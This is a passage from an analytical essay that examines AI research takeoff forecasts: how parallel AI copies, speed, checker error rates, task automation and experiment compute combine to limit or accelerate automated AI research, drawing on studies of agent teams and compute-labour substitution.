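Under this formula, the best way for a company to run copies on its chips also depends on λ, which nobody has measured. In Dean's example, the same 1,000 chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. At λ = 0.5, the fast arrangement counts as 1.4 times as much research labour, although it produces far less text, because 30 times the speed is worth more than 440 times as many copies. At λ = 0.7, the slow arrangement counts as 2.4 times as much. The two are equal at about λ = 0.56, in the middle of the range forecasters use.

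### The limit on speed

Full weight for speed assumes that everything in a project gets faster together. Faster thinking doesn't shorten a training run that is already under way, or the time that a manager takes to approve a plan. Computer scientists calculate the effect of such fixed delays with Amdahl's law. If a share w of a project is waiting and the rest becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / s)

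Suppose 60% of a project's time is waiting and the workers think 30 times as fast. The remaining 40% shrinks to 1.3% of the original time, so the project takes 61.3% as long and is only 1.6 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast workers, the speed-up would be less than 1.7. If only 10% of the time is waiting, 30-fold thinking gives a speed-up of 7.7. For it to give a speed-up of 15, waiting must make up no more than 3.4% of the original time.

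Workers can recover some of the loss by doing other things while they wait. A human researcher in this example is busy with any one project 40% of the time, and could fill a working day by running two or three projects at once. A researcher who is 30 times as fast would be busy with each project only about 2% of the time and could run 46. Total output would then rise by the full factor of 30, but most of the gain would come from running about 18 times as many projects, each only 1.6 times as fast. Like other parallel work, these projects duplicate some effort and need coordination. If we apply λ = 0.5 to them, the gain falls to about sevenfold. Both figures assume enough chips for all the extra experiments.

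This estimate is better than 1.6 for a laboratory with many promising projects, but worse for one whose progress depends on a single long chain of results. Both figures assume that researchers keep doing the same kinds of project. Very fast researchers would have a strong incentive to choose projects with less waiting, run shorter experiments, or stop failing experiments early. Amdahl's law does not account for such changes, so it is most reliable over short periods.

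People can also cause the delay. Liang (2026) models work as a series of small decisions, some of which a human has to make because the AI agent's training doesn't cover them. As long as a fixed share of decisions needs a human, human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. Better agents reduce the human effort per decision, but this proportional growth ends only when the share reaches zero. If people had to make 5% of the decisions at their old speed, one after another, the project could run at most 20 times as fast.

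Liang's model, which is simplified and not based on observations of working teams, suggests that the last few per cent of automation could bring a larger acceleration than all the automation before it. Measurements of laboratories where humans still make key decisions may therefore understate the effect of full automation. The model is not evidence that AI can take over those decisions.

### Tests of agent teams

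*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025), by a group at Google and MIT, is the most systematic comparison so far of single AI agents with teams of agents. The researchers compared one agent with four kinds of team: agents who worked independently, agents under a coordinator, agents who talked to each other as equals, and a mixture of the last two. They tested 180 combinations, using models from three developers on four sets of tasks, and gave every arrangement similar tools and the same token budget.

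A team with a coordinator scored 80.9% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which can be split up so that one agent examines revenue while another examines costs. The gains on web research were small, at 9.2% for agents who talked as equals and 0.2% for those under a coordinator. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step changes the materials available for the next.

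Kim and colleagues also estimate that independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work. Using a team tended to stop improving results once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. This suggests that adding copies may help less than expected in forecasts where every copy is already an excellent researcher, although such copies would presumably work on problems that are still too hard for any one of them.

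The equal budgets make the comparison fair, but they also prevent the study from measuring λ. A team in the experiment divides a fixed amount of thinking among its members and uses part of it on messages, whereas additional copies in a takeoff forecast bring additional thinking. A team that loses under an equal budget could therefore win with a larger one, especially on tasks that are easy to divide.

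Anthropic allowed the larger budget in its tests. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search and gives parts of it to several assistants, which work at the same time. With Claude Opus 4 as the leader and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as assistants, the system scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 alone on the company's internal evaluation. Working in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

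The improvement required many more tokens. Anthropic reports that single agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. On a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from doing more thinking in total rather than from dividing it up. Searching for published facts also differs from scientific research, and Anthropic says that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel.

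Its engineers also saw the losses that λ is meant to represent. Early versions started as many as 50 assistants for simple questions. When the lead agent gave vague instructions, assistants repeated each other's searches. The lead agent had to wait for every assistant in a group to finish before continuing, so one slow search could delay everything.

Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined such failures in more detail in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Human experts read more than 150 records of agent teams and identified 14 types of failure, which the researchers then looked for in seven multi-agent systems. Over two fifths of the failures came from the system's design, such as unclear roles or agents repeating finished steps. About a third came from poor cooperation, such as agents ignoring information from other agents. In most of the remaining cases, the team stopped too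 early or failed to check its result properly.

Many of these faults look fixable, and the models in the study are now well over a year old. Better agents should follow instructions more closely and repeat themselves less. That would raise λ, or Trammell's ceiling, but some steps would still have to be done in order. The study catalogues failures and doesn't measure how output grows with team size, so it helps explain a low λ but can't be used to estimate λ.

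Together, the experiments suggest that a single λ for all of AI research is too simple. Searching the literature, hunting for bugs and trying many settings of the same algorithm are easy to divide among copies, but choosing each experiment based on the last one is much harder to divide. As a company adds copies, it will probably run out of easily divided work first, so the effective λ should fall. A forecaster who takes 0.6 or 0.7 from small teams and applies it to a thousandfold increase is therefore likely to overestimate the gain, unless coordination tools also improve quickly.

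### From more code to more products

Better coding tools can increase the amount of code people write much more than the amount of software they finish. Suppose writing code makes up 40% of the work behind each release, and AI makes that part three times as fast while design, review and testing stay the same. By Amdahl's law, the company can release about 1.4 times as much software. The number of lines written or changes proposed could triple, and it could rise further if programmers split their work into smaller pieces or used AI for projects they never meant to release.

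λ describes what happens when a company adds workers. Here the same people have better tools for part of their job, so it would be a mistake to infer λ from such a gap. Doing so would give a λ of about 0.28, since 3 to the power 0.28 is about 1.4, and that is well below any value forecasters use.

Output figures from ordinary software development also can't show what would happen if AI did all of the research. In ordinary development, people still decide what to build and whether it is ready, and a company may have no reason to release more products than its customers want. Fully automated research would remove the human reviewers, which could let far more of the extra output through. It could also let through more mistakes, if the AI systems that checked the work missed the same things as those that produced it. And λ has to describe thousands of copies working on one problem, which is very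 different from a programmer working with an AI assistant.

Trammell proposes an experiment that would better measure crowding, meaning how much less each agent adds as more work in parallel. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure each group's progress in a fixed time. Every group would start from the same point, making it easier to separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of later discoveries. Researchers could also repeat the test with better coordination tools to learn how quickly the useful size of a team can grow.

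## Judging whether speed and numbers can replace better reasoning

The formula speed × N^λ leaves out how good each copy is. Forecasters usually add ability as another factor or convert it into extra copies. Both methods produce a single quantity of labour in which speed, numbers and ability can substitute for one another. With λ at 0.5, a company whose copies do work worth half as much as a human's could make up the difference by running them twice as fast or running four times as many.

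Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to this assumption, which comes from the standard economic model of research. The assumption implies that some finite number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, as long as each student's work is worth more than nothing. If a student's work were worth a thousandth of Radford's and λ were 0.6, it would take 100,000 students to match him.

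### How forecasts treat ability

Forethought makes the assumption most openly, by expressing every software improvement as a number of extra copies. The AI Futures Project considers copies a much less natural unit than the quality of research taste.

*AI 2027* keeps the quantities separate for longer. For a superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a factor of 7 for speed, 3 for numbers and 2.5 for ability. After a deduction because the copies all think alike, the product is about 26. A forecaster could still trade one factor for another because they are multiplied, but the milestone's definition limits this by requiring every copy to match the best human researcher first. In a separate estimate, they guessed that having many copies would improve research taste 2- to 8-fold, and having better copies only 1.5- to 5-fold. The total came to 417, which they thought was too high.

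The forecast's later milestones depend mainly on research taste. The forecasters asked eight friends, all current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as the best person there instead of the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, including 3.25 times from research taste alone. They define a superintelligent AI researcher as better than the best human by twice the gap between the median and the best. Since 3.25 squared is about 10, they raise the progress multiplier from 25 to 250. This tenfold increase therefore depends on a very small survey and on the assumption that improvements in taste keep speeding up research at the same rate beyond the human range.

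In the AI Futures Project's later model, better coding lets a project run experiments faster, while better taste increases what it learns from each one. In 38% of simulations, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of the research speed-up arrive sooner than the last, which the modelers call a taste-only singularity. But in the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. Nobody has a long record of measurements of taste itself, so the modelers estimated how quickly it improves from how fast AI has moved through the human range on other skills.

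Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a blog post about *AI 2027*, illustrates how taste could combine with other gains to produce the scenario's final 2,500-fold speed-up. An AI might choose experiments 10 times as well, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid the bugs that ruin half of them, and use 25 times less compute per experiment. Without the first two improvements, which both depend on judgement, the speed-up would be 50-fold.

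Better judgement can clearly replace speed. An AI that chose experiments ten times as valuable could make research go far faster, even if writing the code took as long as before. It is less clear that speed can replace judgement. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He called a mind that was merely faster than a human's "weakly superhuman", and thought that most speculation about superintelligence was only about this kind.

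The example is convincing because a dog has no chance of proving a theorem, however long it lives. But takeoff forecasts concern AI that can already do part of a researcher's job. For the parts the AI does badly, the forecaster needs to know whether its chance of success is small or zero.

### Repeated attempts

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of N tries succeeds is

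1 − (1 − p)^N

If p, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 0.1%, at least one of 1,000 tries will succeed 63% of the time, and at least one of 5,000 will succeed over 99% of the time. More tries don't help if p is zero.

An average success rate can hide this difference. Suppose half of the problems in a field have a 0.2% chance per try and the other half have no chance. The average is still 0.1%, but 1,000 tries would solve only 43% of the problems, and no number of tries would solve more than half.

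Real models' success rates also vary from problem to problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The model solves a problem 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries each would solve 96% of them. The model's measured success rates on the individual problems imply only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of them.

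Even so, with enough tries the model found a correct answer to 98% of the problems, so it must have had a small chance of solving most of those 44. Some of the successes may have been lucky guesses, since the answer is often a single number. Iyengar uses the term "coverage" for the share of problems with at least one correct try. In 2024 Brown and colleagues found that coverage in mathematics, code and formal proofs rises smoothly with the number of tries, often over several orders of magnitude. In 2025 Schaeffer and colleagues traced this regular growth to the wide range of difficulty among problems, which means that each large increase in tries allows some slightly harder problems to be solved.

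Using a different model for some tries may not help much. The per-problem success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B have a correlation of 0.80, so the two models mostly fail on the same problems.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Someone also has to find the correct answer among the wrong ones. Suppose each try has a 0.1% chance of being correct, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 tries, it would accept about 100 correct answers and about 1,000 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers would be right. Making ten times as many tries would produce ten times as many of both, so that percentage would stay the same.

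Iyengar gives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a correct answer when the user picks one of the accepted answers at random. With the same numbers, it gives these results:

| Tries | Perfect checker | Checker that accepts 1% of bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.1% |

With ten tries, the faulty checker is almost as good as a perfect one. By 1,000 tries it has reached its limit, and only a better checker or a better reasoner can raise the result. If each try had a 10% chance of being right instead of 0.1%, about 92% of the answers the same checker accepted would be right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the general rule in its treatment of false positives: for a given checker, the weaker the model, the larger the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For 90% of the 0.1% model's accepted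 answers to be right, the checker could accept only about one in 9,000 wrong answers.

Stronger models can also make checking harder. In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues linked a model's accuracy to its checker's error rate, and Iyengar confirms the link on three sets of programming problems. Stronger models have a larger share of their wrong programs pass the tests, presumably because their mistakes are less obvious. Stroebl and colleagues also found that the best number of attempts is often small.

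The gap between finding a correct answer and recognising it can be very large. On the MATH problems where coverage reached 98%, the model's most common answer was right only about 43% of the time. Software tests have a similar weakness. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Maintainers may reject code that works, so this isn't quite a measure of wrong answers, but it does show that passing the tests can fall far short of finishing the job.

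If a second checker also had to approve each answer and its mistakes were independent of the first's, 91% of the accepted answers would be right. If the two checkers had identical blind spots, the figure would stay at 9%. AI judges fall somewhere between these cases. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote among judges can lower the share of accepted answers that are right, if it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. This happened on those mathematics problems, but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

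*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI agents for economic theory, describes the same danger in actual research. If the AI that writes a proof and the AI that checks it both accept a false intermediate step, the error goes unnoticed. A numerical test may miss it too, particularly if the researcher runs it with only one set of random numbers.

A company can use some of its extra copies to check work more carefully. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tests a system that divides a mathematical solution into parts, looks for errors in each part, and takes 16 votes on whether each suspected error is real. Using smaller parts helped the system reject more of the wrong solutions, but the gains eventually levelled off.

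The best way to divide compute between generating solutions and checking them also varies. In 2025, Singhi and colleagues proposed increasing the number of solutions faster than the number of checks as the budget grows. Iyengar found that every fixed rule of this kind, including an adaptation of theirs, fell at least 2.5 percentage points short of the best choice in at least one setting. Choosing the split after measuring error rates on a small sample came within 0.8 points. A forecaster therefore can't use one general rate to convert extra attempts into correct solutions.

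In research, accepted mistakes can also spoil later work. *NOVA* (2026) models an AI system that saves the results its checker accepts and learns from them. If the rate of wrong acceptances stays constant while new discoveries become rarer, invalid results can accumulate faster than genuine ones, and the system then repeats them. Preventing this requires more checking as discoveries get harder. If checking an idea takes much more work than producing it, checking limits the pace of discovery, and extra copies that only produce ideas add little.

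### Efficiency without capability

Tadepalli's model replaces the single quantity of labour with a range of research tasks. AI can do some of them, and only humans can do the rest. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI produces on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute.

Each has its own elasticity, which describes how it responds to better AI technology. When the level of technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η per cent and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ per cent. The tasks depend on one another, so extra work on one can only partly make up for a shortage on another. Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61. (This is a separate quantity from σ, which concerns labour and experiment compute.)

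If AI can do a share α of the tasks and the supply of AI labour is unlimited, the most research the company can do, as a multiple of what its human staff could do alone, is

1 / (1 − α)^(1 / (1 − 0.61))

The limit is about six when half of the tasks are automated. The table below gives the full formula's results for smaller supplies of AI labour, also measured in multiples of the human staff.

| AI labour | Research with 50% of tasks automated | With 90% | With 99% |
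|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 | 958 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 367 | 134,000 |

When AI can do only half of the tasks, increasing its labour from 10 to 1,000 times the human staff raises research output by about a third, because the same few people still have to do the other half. Improving AI's capability but not its efficiency can also add little. If AI labour stays at 10 times the human staff, going from 90% to 99% automation adds almost nothing to output, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks.

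With a fixed number of chips and people, progress can keep accelerating only if every doubling of cumulative research more than doubles both efficiency and the limit that human-only tasks impose. If only efficiency more than doubles, progress may speed up for a while, but the remaining human tasks eventually slow it down. This economic argument resembles Vinge's dog example, except that human researchers can still contribute what the AI can't.

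Capability looks like the smaller problem when Tadepalli estimates the two rates from recent data. Each doubling of cumulative research produces 1.07 doublings of efficiency and 3.45 doublings of the limit. In simulations that vary the inputs across plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49% of runs, only the capability condition holds in 37%, and only the efficiency condition holds in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are weak and the ranges only reflect published estimates.

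The capability figure is probably too optimistic. No public list of AI research tasks exists, so Tadepalli relies on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The calculation assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. On this assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the work that still needed a human. But a good researcher may need only an hour to decide which experiment to run and days to write the code. The calculation would treat an AI with a horizon of several days as able to do both. If the last tasks left to humans are short and depend on judgement, AIs with longer horizons might still be unable to do them.

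Tadepalli's model is only partly strict about ability, because within each task it again treats better work and more work as interchangeable. An AI that chose experiments better than any human would count only as more efficient, so the model leaves out the main cause of a takeoff in the AI Futures Project's forecast. It also leaves out experiment compute and never reaches full automation.

### Mathematics as a test case

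Mathematics is the field best suited to repeated attempts, because a computer can check a fully formal proof with little computation and almost no risk of error. AI has improved very quickly there. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, notes that models struggled with high-school competitions in 2024, reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and were producing hundreds of research results by autumn 2026. He includes OpenAI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. The solution took 88 hours. Patel treats it as established, but his argument would still have considerable support if the solution turned out to contain an error.

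In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord agrees that AI can now prove important theorems but thinks proof is only one part of mathematics. Someone also has to decide what to prove. The number of possible statements grows exponentially with their length, so a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would still not get through them all before the stars burnt out. Being able to recognise an interesting question wouldn't be enough, because there are too many statements to look at. Mathematicians somehow find good questions without considering most of the bad ones.

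Ord thinks there is very little evidence about whether AI can come up with good questions. Without a good way to score questions, researchers can't easily measure this skill or train AI to have it. He considers the invention of new fields even more important. The basic ideas of higher-dimensional and curved geometry are simple enough to have been explained to Euclid in an afternoon, but nobody thought of them for another two thousand years, so having many capable people and a lot of time was not enough.

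Patel replies that AI made its recent progress in mathematics without being able to ask deep questions or found new fields, and that AI research needs those abilities even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, which takes more than solving conjectures, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter. Much progress could therefore come from trying many combinations of known ideas, which is what current AI does best.

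Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. He reports that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier. Several researchers already knew about attention, its central mechanism, and saw that it could help models train in parallel and handle longer texts.

Picking out the right combination is much easier in hindsight, though. Just 50 possible changes to a training method can be combined in about 10^15 ways, so an AI company faces a version of Ord's problem. Its researchers can ignore most combinations because they have some idea of what is likely to work, which is a large part of research taste. Patel may be right that AI already has enough of this skill to search well, but we can't tell from the mathematical results, because people had already posed many of the problems.

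Checking is also harder in AI research than in formal mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not. To find out whether a training method works, researchers have to train a model with it. They usually start with a small one, and some improvements disappear at a larger scale. Suppose 2% of proposed changes would help a full-sized model, and the small test approves 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Then only about 14% of the approved changes would help. Researchers would have to test the other 86% at full scale before they could reject them.

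### Research questions without an answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions whose answers can't be checked automatically. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each paper, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the central research question, six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded what the agents wrote.

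The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own. However, they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings.

More speed or more money would probably not have made these two attempts succeed. Both agents finished with time left and less than half of the model budget spent. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction. Better checking might not have helped either. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the problems that the human authors later raised, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats.

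This counts against one of the expectations in *AI 2027*. Second Thoughts reports Lifland's argument that, to manage large programming projects, AI will have to learn to notice when it is following the wrong approach, and that this judgement will then carry over to other work. The agents in the study could already program well enough to complete the engineering, but they still had trouble abandoning bad approaches.

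Two papers are very little evidence, however. An agent that succeeded 30% of the time would fail both times about half the time, and running a few dozen such agents would almost certainly produce a good paper. A repeat of one test with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results, which makes it less likely that the particular model or software caused the failures. The human graders knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

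They had good reason to avoid ordinary peer review, which is a poor check when a developer can easily make many attempts. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If a committee accepts a weak paper 10% of the time, a developer who submits 20 weak papers has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. An announcement that an AI-written paper has passed peer review therefore means little unless the developer also says how many others were rejected.

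### Which research tasks have cheap, reliable checks

AI research contains both kinds of work, so a forecaster can ask task by task how someone would recognise a good result.

| Research task | How to check it | Main weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Making an algorithm faster | Run it and compare speed and output | The tests may miss rare errors |
| Training a small model faster | Measure the time needed to reach a set quality | The gain may not carry over to large models |
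| Reproducing a published result | Compare the numbers | The published result may be wrong |
| Improving a small model's answers | Score it on a benchmark | The score can rise without a general improvement |
| Adding a feature to a large program | Run the program's tests | Passing code may still be unacceptable |
| Changing how the largest models train | Train a large model | Each check is slow and very expensive |
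| Choosing a question or judging whether a result matters | Ask experts or wait for later work | Experts disagree, and later work can take years |

Extra copies are most useful on the first four tasks, where checks are easy enough to repeat many times. Kirgis and colleagues list more than ten projects of this type. In several, agents have beaten human experts, including at training a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. These results support Patel's view that persistent search works in AI research as well as in mathematics, but they come from the tasks where we would expect it to work.

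Developers may be able to create checks for judgement too. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest asking an AI to predict the result of an experiment before it runs, or training it only on data up to a certain date and asking it to name the most promising breakthroughs of the following six months. The answers to such questions are already known or soon will be, so developers could use them to train research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that reliable answers for such tasks seem very hard to obtain. Records of past research also show only what happened to the ideas people tried, not what would have happened to the ones they ignored.

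Some faults appear only when people use a system in the real world. Second Thoughts gives the example of Waymo, a self-driving car company that rented a car park beside two blocks of flats in San Francisco. When many of its empty cars gathered there at night, they began honking at each other, which the developers evidently hadn't expected. A company could run a million copies of a simulated car without finding this fault if its simulator never put many cars together in a car park.

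## Adding compute for experiments

A company's AI copies all test their ideas on the same chips, however many copies it runs. Researchers can rarely work out from theory alone whether a change to a training method will help, so they train one model with the change and one without it, then compare the two.

### Doing more with the same chips

Extra labour can't make chips, but it can cut the waste in experiments. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chip-days for experiments, where a chip-day is one chip running for one day. Each test uses 100 chip-days, bugs ruin one test in five, and 5% of the ideas would help. The laboratory can run 100 tests, of which 80 give a valid result and 4 find an improvement. With much more labour, it could make these changes one after another:

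| Change, added to those above it | Valid tests | Improvements found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 4 |
| Check the code first, so that bugs ruin no tests | 100 | 5 |
| Stop tests of bad ideas a quarter of the way through | 348 | 17 |
| Choose better ideas, so that 10% of them help | 308 | 31 |
| Run every test at half the size | 615 | 62 |

The laboratory now finds about 15 times as many improvements as before, but most of these savings have a limit. Even if every idea were good and no test had a bug, 100 full-size tests could find only 100 improvements, 25 times as many as at the start. After that, the laboratory can find more only by making its tests smaller, and at some point a small test no longer predicts what happens in a large model. Early stopping also discards some good ideas that look bad at first, and the table doesn't include this loss.

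Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) describes the slowdown that sceptics expect next. They argue that researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more experiments. Once the laboratory has no waste left to cut, they expect its progress to slow unless it gets more chips. Davidson thinks this will probably happen late in an explosion rather than early.

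### How companies divide their compute

AI companies already spend far more on experiments and other research than on training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final training runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models, and other research.

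These shares are rough. For OpenAI, Epoch AI started from press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. It then estimated the cost of GPT-4.5's final training run from the likely number of chips and the time they ran. For the other models, it started from the likely number of operations. MiniMax's share would fall to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, one of which has a very uncertain cost.

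Anthropic also spends most of its compute budget on research. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the company spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, by Tom's Hardware, reports that compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Serving customers took at most 27% of that, while training, research and the company's own use of Claude took an estimated 66% or more.

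Companies find experiments well worth paying for at current prices, but that doesn't show how well they could manage with fewer experiments and much more labour. Some compute is clearly still wasted. Denain and Wu point out that chips used for research spend more time idle than chips in a final training run, while researchers fix bugs or prepare the next test. If better preparation doubled the useful work from each chip, the laboratory would in effect have twice as much compute for experiments.

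A company behind the leaders can save compute by reading their publications, training on their models' output, and skipping ideas that have already failed. MiniMax's budget, about a thirty-fifth of OpenAI's, is therefore weak evidence that a company could do good research with very little compute in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when it would have nobody to copy.

### The constant-elasticity formula

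Forecasters need a formula for how much extra labour helps when experiment compute stays the same. Most use one that economists developed for factories, where labour works with machines:

Y = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, L is research labour and K is experiment compute, each as a multiple of its starting level. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of labour at the start. The exponent ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

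When ρ is 1, labour and compute are perfect substitutes and the formula averages them. As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and, with equal weights, Y approaches the square root of L × K. When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and limited compute caps Y, because L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving only the compute term.

If α = 0.5, K = 1, ρ = −0.2 and labour rises to 1,000 times its starting level, then L^ρ is about 0.25, and its average with K^ρ, which is 1, is about 0.626. Research then goes 0.626^(−5), or about 10.4, times as fast. As labour grows without limit, the average falls towards 0.5 and research speed approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32, times its starting level. The table shows how quickly the results diverge for other values of ρ.

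| ρ | σ | Pace with 30 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.5 | 32 | 316 | None |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 4.7 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 4.1 | 10.4 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Labour in this table means labour after the parallel penalty. A workforce 1,000 times as large as the human staff and 30 times as fast counts as about 950 times the labour at λ = 0.5, so it belongs in the middle column. Depending on ρ, it speeds up research by a factor of 2 to about 31.

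Forecasters who argue about ρ often leave the weight α at 0.5, but α matters too. If a company has chosen the cheapest mix of labour and compute, each input's weight equals its share of research spending. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and at most $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Compute's weight is therefore probably above 0.5. If it is 0.6, the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 drops from 32 to 13.

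The ceiling also rises in proportion to compute, and no company's compute is fixed. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If experiment compute quadrupled during a year-long takeoff, a ceiling of 32 would rise to 128 by the end. Compute would grow more slowly than spending if a shortage raised chip prices.

### Estimating σ from AI companies

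Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made what they describe as the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They used 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data start with DeepMind in 2014 and end in 2024.

They assume that each company chooses the cheapest mix of labour and compute for the research it wants to do. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, the company will use more compute per worker, and σ measures the strength of this response:

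research compute per worker = constant × (wage / price of compute)^σ

They took logarithms, allowed each company its own constant, and found that a σ of 2.58 best fitted the data. At that value, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and there is no ceiling.

However, the formula treats a given amount of compute as equally useful for research whatever the size of the company's main models. Larger models may require larger experiments. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which they calculated by dividing research compute by training compute. This version gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0, extra labour achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments grows with it.

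An invented example shows how the same history can give both answers. Suppose that, over several years, the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages. A company's research compute and the size of its training runs both grow 1,000-fold, while its staff grows 2.5-fold. Compute per worker has risen 400-fold in response to the tenfold fall in price, so σ is about 2.6. But a frontier-sized experiment now needs 1,000 times as much compute, which makes it 100 times as expensive relative to wages. The company still runs the same number of these experiments, so the number per worker has fallen to 0.4 times its earlier level. Measured this way, σ is only about 0.2.

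The assumption that research compute and training compute grow together is also the weakest part of the real data. Whitfill and Wu relied on a report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and they used the same fraction for every company and year. So the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes in their data. They admit that this could make the second estimate "badly wrong".

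Wu's later work with Denain suggests that the fraction is far too low. If final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute, everything else used about nine times as much as those runs, compared with the third assumed here. An error in the fraction wouldn't affect σ if it were the same factor throughout, because the constant in the equation would absorb it. But the fraction probably changed between 2014 and 2024, as training runs grew from small projects into the companies' main product.

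The other data also required guesswork. DeepMind's accounts give reliable wages up to 2023, and OpenAI's do for 2016 to 2018, but Whitfill and Wu estimated most of the other wages from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. They also had to guess which chips each company used each year. The headcounts are imprecise too, because they include salespeople and managers.

They checked whether the results survived several changes:

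| Version | σ with compute as the input | σ with frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

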